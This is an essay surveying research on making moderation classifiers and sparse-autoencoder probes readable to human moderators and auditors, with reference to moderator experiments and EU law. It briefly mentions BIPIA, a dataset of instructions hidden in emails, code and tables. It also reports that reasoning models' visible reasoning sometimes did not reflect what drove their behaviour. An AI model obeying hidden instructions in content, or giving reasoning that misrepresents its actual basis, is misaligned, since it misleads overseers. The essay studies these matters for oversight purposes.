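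A reviewer would still depend on labels, which people and models produce for features as they do for neurons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found some that were wrong. One feature picked out places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. A feature labelled "threats" could fail in the same way, and a reviewer might wrongly take its inactivity on a French message as evidence that the message was safe.

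Labels can also reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut in the dataset. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the most useful features responded mainly to full stops. It was useful because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in one. They then found the same shortcut without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where its score was highest.

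### The cost in accuracy

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with ordinary methods on 113 classification tasks, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on new data. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average performance. SAE probes also did not help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

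Tillman and Mossing obtained better results on moderation data. Using GPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million features, they trained probes for harassment and violence on passages that experts had labelled by hand. With enough training data, the SAE probes beat probes on raw activations. For harassment, a probe with only ten features performed competitively, and a reviewer could read a list that short. However, Tillman and Mossing measured only detection and did not test what the ten features meant. The SAE probes also generalised worse from English to other languages than the raw-activation probes did, as one would expect from the living-room feature.

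Fomin chose SAE features for explanations because polysemantic neurons are hard to characterise. On Llama-3.1-8B, this choice lowered the AUC on held-out datasets from 0.912 to 0.838. In the accuracies below, also on held-out datasets, whether neurons or SAE features do better depends on the model.

| Model | Raw activations (%) | SAE features (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.8 | 74.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.0 | 81.2 |
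| Gemma-3-27B | 68.3 | 76.2 |

About five of the seven points of the gap on the smaller Llama come from BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. BIPIA supplies a seventh of all the texts, and the SAE probe classified 26% of its texts correctly, compared with 63% for the raw probe. For other kinds of content, the loss of accuracy may be small enough to accept in return for readable features. This assumes that the features are readable and aren't dataset shortcuts, and Fomin's retention scores raise the possibility that many of them are shortcuts.

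### Features that change with the training run

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether learned features are a property of the model that any competent engineer would find. They used transcoders, which, like SAEs, work through sparse features. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input.

In 13 published transcoders, many features have directions that closely match those of a single neuron. These "neuron features" are usually a minority of the learned features, but they account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a typical neuron feature is active about a third as often as its neuron. This suggests that such features are readable partly because they ignore the neuron's weaker activations, which a simple threshold on the neuron could also do.

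The remaining features represent many concepts that no single neuron captures. In the two-word test, the top text for a learned feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time. But few of these features reappear when the transcoder is retrained. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of several sizes for the same Gemma layer and looked for features with a close match in a second training run. In the smallest, with about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match, and most of those were neuron features. In the largest, with about a million, only 22,000 did. Two engineers could therefore give a reviewer largely different sets of features for the same model. Neither set need be wrong, but the difference makes it harder to treat a feature as *the* concept the model uses.

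### Features that change with the wording

The active features also depend on how a user presents a request. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave 1,000 prompts to eight language models with 27 published SAEs. They added an irrelevant sentence, wrapped the prompt in a different format, or made small edits to words and punctuation. In all 27 SAEs, the added sentences and new formats changed the features more than the small edits did, and many of the changes recurred in the same direction across variants.

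They then trained two linear safety probes on SAE features, one for Gemma 3 4B and one for Llama 3.1 8B, and measured how much each feature contributed to the change in score when the prompt changed. On average, the features that repeatedly shifted contributed about twice as much as those with the largest weights. Ranking features by weight is therefore a poor way to explain why a probe flags a request in one format but not in another.

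A short list of the shifting features did better. For each prompt, 20 of them accounted for 43% of the total contribution to the change on Gemma and 56% on Llama. Adding their effect to the probe's original safety margin also improved predictions of which prompts the probe would repeatedly misclassify in new variants, raising the AUROC from 0.863 to 0.935 on Gemma and from 0.901 to 0.958 on Llama.

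### Labelled safety features

Safe-SAIL provides the strongest evidence so far for units that a moderator could understand. Weng and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, trained SAEs on five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and published descriptions of 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror.

To find these features, they had a language model rewrite each risky query without the risky concept. A news item about a knife attack, for example, became one about a physical altercation. If $Q_C$ is the number of original queries that activate a feature, $Q_D$ the number of rewritten ones that do, and $n$ the number of pairs, then

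$$\text{precision} = \frac{Q_C}{Q_C + Q_D}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{Q_C}{n}.$$

They kept features with a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2. For example, a feature that is active on 30 of 100 originals and 6 of their rewrites passes, with a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.30. They set the recall threshold low because a feature may cover only one kind of violence. The precision threshold is easier to meet than it looks, because each query is compared only with its own rewrite. A feature that also responded to sports reports could easily pass if neither version was about sport.

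Weng and colleagues then compared three models as writers of the descriptions.

| Model writing the descriptions | Average correlation | Descriptions above 0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 0.186 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.286 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.325 | 80 |

They regard descriptions with a correlation above 0.2 as interpretable to people, which is a low standard. Even a correlation of 0.325 means the predictions account for only about 11% of the variation in a feature's activation. The descriptions are informative, but a reviewer who knew only the description would often be wrong about when the feature is active. All three models date from early 2025, and the large differences between them suggest that newer models could do better.

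Even a description with a good score may be misleading. One feature, with a correlation above 0.4, has a description that covers number codes common on Chinese adult sites, parts of web addresses, and programming syntax. The description presents the syntax as part of the sites' technical machinery. It seems at least as likely that the feature is polysemantic and that the model writing the description invented a connection between the parts. Weng and colleagues do score how many unrelated concepts each description contains, but the scoring model sees only the description, so it would miss the problem if the description made unrelated concepts seem related.

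Other results support the descriptions. Weng and colleagues asked the model about 20 real adult websites and 20 invented ones with similar addresses. A feature described as responding to sexual content was much more active on the real sites than on the invented ones, so it did not depend only on how the address looked. The exception was OnlyFans, which the model confidently classified as an adult site even though this feature and two related ones were barely active. In another test, an English request involving child sexual abuse activated features for the individual words, then features for sexual exploitation, and the model refused. A harmful request in Hindi activated the exploitation features weakly or not at all, and the model did not respond safely.

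Weng and colleagues also built a viewer that shows the most active safety features at each token of any query, with their descriptions and correlation scores. This is much closer to what a reviewer needs than SIREN's index numbers. But the viewer shows only activations, so a moderator would still need the weights of a probe trained on these features to explain a flag.

### Features inspected one at a time

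Weng and colleagues steered the model with some of their features and found effects consistent with the descriptions, but say they have not systematically validated the whole set. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows that testing each feature once, at one strength, may not be enough.

They studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B that is most strongly activated by texts containing a chatbot's disclaimers about being an AI. When the feature was left unchanged, 87.5% of replies to questions about the model's identity contained a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers, but at the highest strength there were none. At half that strength, the model replied in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of these replies were fully coherent. A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result, in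 which a collective "we" replaced the disclaimer. The label fitted the feature at its usual strength but did not predict how the model would respond at other strengths.

Features can matter jointly even when none of them seems to matter alone. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model's recipes and car-repair instructions stayed intact when any one feature was suppressed, but suppressing all three left sentences with placeholders where the content should have been. None of the labels would lead a reader to expect an effect on recipes. Because the joint edit was almost twice as large as a single one, they compared it with random edits that distorted the activations equally. By a strict test, 7 of 72 replies contained placeholder text after the joint edit, compared with 6 of 2,400 after the random edits.

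These experiments concern the style of small chat models, not harm, and a search through 50 features of the Qwen model found no other coherent switch of voice. Such joint effects also don't change the breakdown of a linear probe's score. They matter when a reviewer takes a feature's label to describe what the feature does in the model's own behaviour.

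## Do these explanations help people review moderation decisions?

Suppose a probe relies on 20 accurately labeled features, and a moderator can see how much each one contributed to a flag. Whether this list is useful depends on the moderator's task. No published experiment seems to have had moderators review flags using a sparse probe's neurons, weights or contributions, so the evidence has to come from studies of other explanations.

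### What a reviewer needs to know

A moderator usually has to decide a single case, such as whether a message that mentions poison breaks the rule on dangerous instructions. To do this, the moderator needs the message, its context and the rule. They could decide correctly without knowing that a probe exists, so an explanation can help mainly by saving time.

Spotting a wrong flag is harder because reviewers have already seen the system's answer. Knowing what in the message raised the score helps. If someone asks how to kill a Python process and the display shows that the word "kill" caused the flag, the mistake is obvious.

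Auditors look for systematic faults, so they need to know what the classifier relies on across thousands of messages. One flagged email can't show that a probe responds to the layout of emails. Auditors need a general list of what the probe relies on, in terms a person can recognise, and a way to remove an item and see what changes. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) proposes a similar standard for toxicity classifiers, under which an auditor should be able to see the intermediate evidence for a prediction and modify it without retraining the whole model. With a sparse probe on labelled features, the auditor only has to set a weight to zero to make such a change.

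### Deciding a case faster

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments with professional moderators. Each of 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three formats. One format showed only the post. Another added a "generic explanation", the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. The third, structured format instead marked the relevant words and their roles. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, for example, it would tag "immigrants" as the target and the comparison as dehumanising.

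The policy rule had no measurable effect on speed. The tagged words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the 18.14-second average, which is about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. Such savings matter because people still do most of this work. According to *HateBuffer* (2025), X reported in 2024 that it had automatically handled only 0.25% of the posts flagged for hate speech.

With the tagged words, nine moderators were significantly faster, 13 showed no clear difference and three were slower. Those three had all used the tagged format first, while they were still getting used to the posts, so unfamiliarity rather than the tags may have slowed them down.

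In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the policy rule only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored it completely, while 60% said they had used the tagged words consistently. Experienced moderators know the policy by heart, so they learn little from seeing it quoted. They would learn even less from SIREN's list of neurons because, unlike the policy rule, it is the same whatever the supposed violation.

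People wrote the explanations in this experiment because Calabrese and colleagues wanted to measure the value of explanations that are mostly right, and the best model then available for producing structured explanations had an F1 of only 53%. Newer models can probably write better explanations, but the time saved in practice will depend on how often those explanations are correct.

### Catching a wrong flag

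Calabrese and colleagues also gave moderators some deliberately wrong explanations. In each format, 80 of the 800 posts broke no rule. In the two formats with explanations, these posts had an explanation altered to suggest a violation, and another 80 posts were hateful but had a wrong explanation. Neither format changed accuracy significantly, even on these posts. The tagged words therefore made moderators faster without misleading them, but did not help them catch wrong flags. The accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain because the answers counted as correct came from crowd workers, whom a platform would normally trust less than its own moderators.

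Less experienced reviewers may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier study in which wrong explanations could change crowd workers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

The planted explanations were also meant to look convincing. They did not come from a real classifier, so the experiment could not test whether a faithful explanation of a wrong flag would reveal the error by looking odd.

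Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested explanations that were faithful by construction. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its prediction alone or its weights as well. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed, and the model's predictions were the same across conditions except for one unusual apartment.

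Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because on ordinary apartments its predictions were better than theirs.

Visible weights also made a large error harder to correct. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights had all the information they needed to spot the problem, but on average they stayed closer to the model's inflated price than those who did not see them. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

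Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who later saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

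The participants were lay people pricing apartments, and a moderator might be more careful with a message. But even eight visible weights were a burden. In the first two experiments, participants who saw them made larger pricing errors on ordinary apartments than the other groups given a model. A list of hundreds of neurons would be much worse. The third experiment also suggests having moderators judge the message before they see why the probe flagged it, as a simple precaution.

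### Explanations that persuade

A written explanation is easier to read than a column of weights, but it can make people too trusting. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied 450 lay people in Germany who reported illegal posts on a simulated social network. One group worked without AI. Another saw one suggested legal provision, highlighted, with a short rationale. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. Each participant with AI help reported one post where the help was correct and one where it favoured the wrong provision.

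| Type of help | Correct choices when the AI was right (%) | Correct choices when the AI was wrong (%) | Median time when the AI was right (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provision with a rationale | 86.7 | 46.0 | 204 |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0 | 74.0 | 236 |

Showing people the arguments for and against prevented many mistakes but added about half a minute per report. When the AI was right, accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the two kinds of help, but the experiment was too small to show that they were equally good. The single suggestion was most harmful when the wrong provision was close to the right one.

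It is less clear that the arguments themselves caused the improvement. The two formats also differed in whether they highlighted an answer, and many of the alternative provisions had only weak or placeholder arguments. Participants may have done better mainly because no answer was selected for them. If so, the benefit might not carry over to moderation queues, because a flag always suggests an answer.

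Other studies also find that explanations make people more willing to accept advice. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that correct rationales increased people's trust in the AI and their adoption of its advice in fact-checking tasks. They warn that poorly designed rationales can lead people to trust it too much or too little. *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, an article in the trade publication iStart, describes a study of people screening business ideas. Written explanations made the evaluators especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea, including wrong ones. A flag resembles a recommendation to reject, so if moderators did the same, they would remove more harmless messages.

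People sometimes accept wrong advice because checking it takes effort. In *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, describes research suggesting that how often they do so depends on the effort and benefit of engaging with an explanation. By this reasoning, highlighted words have an advantage over an explanation such as "layer 9, neuron 1,204" because a moderator can check them against the message at a glance.

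Engagement also mattered in an experiment modelled on X's Community Notes, where users write corrections to misleading posts. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) reports that, among participants who engaged with AI feedback on their notes, counterarguments were the type of feedback most likely to lead to an improvement. The participants who chose to engage may already have been more willing to revise, so moderators who have to read counterarguments might benefit less.

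### Removing a classifier's bad reasons

The best evidence that reading a classifier's internal features can be useful comes from auditing. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features behind a classifier's decisions and removes the irrelevant ones.

The test used a classifier that was deliberately given a severe fault. The classifier used Pythia-70M to read professional biographies and tell professors from nurses. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it could label every training example correctly by detecting gender alone. The labels didn't show whether it was meant to detect profession or gender.

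SHIFT first estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier's performance, which left 67 features to inspect. Marks and colleagues looked at the texts that activated each feature most and at the words whose probabilities changed when they removed it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, including one that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then set the 55 features to zero inside the language model, and in one version also retrained the classifier on the same biased data.

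The table shows the classifier's performance on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four on which the classifier performed worst.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
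| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| After removing 55 neurons | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT removed nearly all the reliance on gender, and after retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data. Choosing features by judging their relevance worked better than choosing them with the gender labels. When Marks and colleagues used the labels to choose which 55 features to remove, profession accuracy was the same but worst-group accuracy was lower, at 62.9%.

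Marks and colleagues also tried this with neurons, which is especially relevant to SIREN because both use "neuron" for any coordinate of the model's internal state. They found essentially none of the neurons interpretable, so they could not tell which to remove and abandoned the attempt. The fourth row of the table shows the result when they used the balanced data to choose the neurons instead. Even with this advantage, removing neurons worked much less well than removing features that a person had judged irrelevant.

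However, the researchers judged the features themselves, and they knew what to look for because they had built the gender bias into the training data. Gender also leaves obvious traces in text, such as pronouns. An outside auditor who didn't know the fault in advance might miss a subtler shortcut, such as a feature that responds to the phrasing of requests.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the task with a sparse linear classifier trained on SAE features, a method closer to a sparse probe. Its results are comparable to SHIFT's. Features were again selected by hand, but this time by identifying those correlated with gender, so the selection did not test whether anyone could discover the problem from the list.

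Later work has often tested explanations without people. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an automated version of SHIFT that chooses features with a probe trained to predict gender. This makes it easier to compare autoencoders, but someone must have already identified the shortcut. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) examines whether a few SAE features are enough to tell that a classifier was trained on toxic comments. The explanation became more valuable as the number of features rose from one to three, then levelled off, which suggests that a short list can be enough. But the "human" decisions came from Qwen3-14B, a language model prompted to stand in for a person.

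### Audits with people and with AI agents

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, did test people, but only six. The participants looked at 48 comments that mentioned race, with highlights showing which words had influenced a hate-speech classifier, and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The researchers compared these ratings with a direct measurement, the change in the classifier's probability when they replaced the words for one racial group with words for another.

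The most useful highlights showed how much the score changed when each word was removed. Ratings based on these highlights had a correlation of 0.43 with the measured bias. The correlation was 0.34 when the highlights also showed whether a word pushed the score up or down, and four of the six participants said that highlights without a direction helped them more. A gradient-based method received the highest score for interpretability, but ratings based on it had a correlation of only 0.12. The study is too small to rank the methods reliably, but it shows that the explanation people find clearest can be a poor guide to bias.

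The preference for highlights that don't show direction is a problem for lists of contributions, because an accurate list has to include each contribution's sign. A display could show only the sizes first and add the signs in a second view.

An auditor can also decide in advance where to trust a classifier. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) asked 240 crowd workers to write keyword rules describing the content on which a moderation classifier was trustworthy. The researchers consider this approach promising. It turns what people learn about a classifier into a rule for future cases, which no explanation of a single flag can do.

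The least encouraging recent result comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether tools for reading activations help an AI agent predict how a language model will respond to an edited prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30. The agents had to predict whether such an edit would change the model's behaviour. One agent saw only the original conversation, while others could also request the labels of the most active SAE features or use one of two tools that describe activations in words.

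None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for two language models under study and for agents built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The tools' outputs usually mentioned the behaviour and the concept behind it, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For one tool, a judge found an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

A moderator faces the same kind of question when asking whether a message would have passed without a certain word. But the comparison is a little unfair to sparse probes, because a contribution measures exactly how much a feature moved the probe's score, which a list of active features does not. Karvonen and colleagues also note that the same kinds of tools helped in earlier tests, where an auditor had to discover an unusual behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. The tools may be better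 for finding planted behaviours than for explaining ordinary decisions.

### Token scores

SIREN's token-level scores are the easiest alternative to a neuron list, since they need no further training. They come in two versions, and a reviewer could easily misread either.

Jiao and colleagues score each token separately and present the scores in word clouds, but they do not measure how accurately the scores locate harmful words. The network was trained on averages over whole texts. Single tokens vary much more than averages do, so when the network scores them, many of its inputs will be unlike anything in its training data.

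A display of these scores could also fail to show the harm. Suppose neuron 1 responds to dangerous topics and neuron 2 to requests for instructions, and the network outputs the smaller of their two activations. A text has two tokens, one with activations of 1 and 0 and the other with 0 and 1. Each token scores 0 on its own, but each neuron's activation averages 0.5 across the text, so the text scores 0.5. The detector could therefore flag the text even though the display colours none of its words.

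The other version is a by-product of streaming detection, where SIREN checks a reply as the model writes it. At each token, SIREN averages the activations of all the tokens so far and computes a new score from that average. The hundredth token therefore contributes only a hundredth of the average used for its own score. Jiao and colleagues show an example with every token coloured by this running score. A red token means that the text up to that point scores as harmful, but the cause may lie several sentences earlier.

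A more reliable method would be to delete each word in turn, run SIREN again and show how far the score for the whole message falls. This takes one run per word, which is practical for the few messages that reach a human reviewer, although deleting words can produce texts that the detector scores unreliably.

Highlighted words can show patterns in a classifier's decisions as well as explain a single flag. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used Shapley values to study a harmful-content classifier and found that its predictions closely followed explicit words, which may explain some of its mistakes on subtler messages. When the meaning depends on context, however, the explanation spreads over many words and becomes harder to read.

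### Labelled features, policy rules and rationales

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a sparse probe that produces a readable list of features, though it detects AI-generated text rather than harm. They had a language model describe each SAE feature, kept only the features whose descriptions predicted their activations well, and trained an L1 probe on those. To explain a decision, the system lists the features that contributed most, along with their descriptions. Unlike SIREN's layer probes, this probe makes the final decision, so the contributions add up exactly to its score.

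Making the probe readable reduced its accuracy only slightly. The filtered version that did best on unfamiliar texts had an AUC of 96.9% on familiar ones, compared with 99.8% for a language model that Dugan and colleagues had fine-tuned as a detector. On one test set of unfamiliar texts, the filtered version did much better than the fine-tuned model, with 95.3% against 85.6%. A harm probe of this kind would be the natural candidate for a trial with moderators. Its list of features might be more useful to an auditor than to a moderator, who would still have to find the part of the message that activated each feature.

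A harm category or policy rule is shorter than an explanation based on probe weights and takes no technical knowledge to understand. SIREN's two labels can't show which category or rule applies. A classifier trained on categories could, but Snapchat's moderators made little use of the policy rule when they had it. This information would probably help most with routing messages to specialists or training new staff.

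A written rationale can connect the words of a message to a rule, much as the tagged words did, but it is hard to tell whether it describes why the message was flagged. Karvonen and colleagues applied their method to reasoning models and found cases where the visible reasoning did not reflect what had driven the model's behaviour. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues found that rationales written by language models were less reliable than word-level explanations for detecting bias.

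A rationale that misdescribes the classifier can still contain a good argument about the message. If the rationale is that a user asked for the lethal dose of a named drug, which breaks a cited rule, a moderator can check the message and the rule, then uphold the flag for a sound reason. The rationale would still mislead an auditor about why the classifier flagged the message.

### The legal duty to give reasons

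Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that restricts a user's content to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The service has to give the facts behind the decision, cite the law or contract term it relied on, and explain why it considers the content to break that law or term. It also has to disclose any use of automation and tell the user how to challenge the decision. The duty covers services that store what users post, so it applies more clearly to a social network than to a chatbot.

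A list of neurons would satisfy almost none of these requirements. It could support the disclosure that the service used automated means, but it doesn't identify the rule or any facts about the message that a user could dispute. Highlighted words supply some of the facts, and a harm category helps to identify the rule. Experienced moderators rarely looked at the policy rule, but a user who receives the statement needs it because they may never have read the policy.

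If a moderator makes the decision, the statement should give the moderator's reasons, and the probe's explanation only describes how the message reached the queue. If the service removes the message automatically, there are no moderator's reasons to give. Sekwenz and colleagues note that language models already generate statements of reasons under the Act. Such a statement might cite a rule that the message does break, even though the classifier responded to something else. The user would then be appealing against a reason that played no part in the decision.

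Choosing the right rule and explaining that choice are also different skills. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment, participants had to write reasons for their reports, as Article 16 of the Act requires of people who report illegal content. Neither form of AI help made these reasons measurably better than those of people working alone, even though one form, arguments for and against, led more participants to the correct provision when the AI was wrong. A service therefore can't assume that showing moderators better explanations will help them write better ones for users.

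A probe comes closer to meeting the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues quote as requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved" in algorithmic decisions. A short list of labelled features with their contributions could plausibly count as meaningful, but 571 index numbers probably would not.
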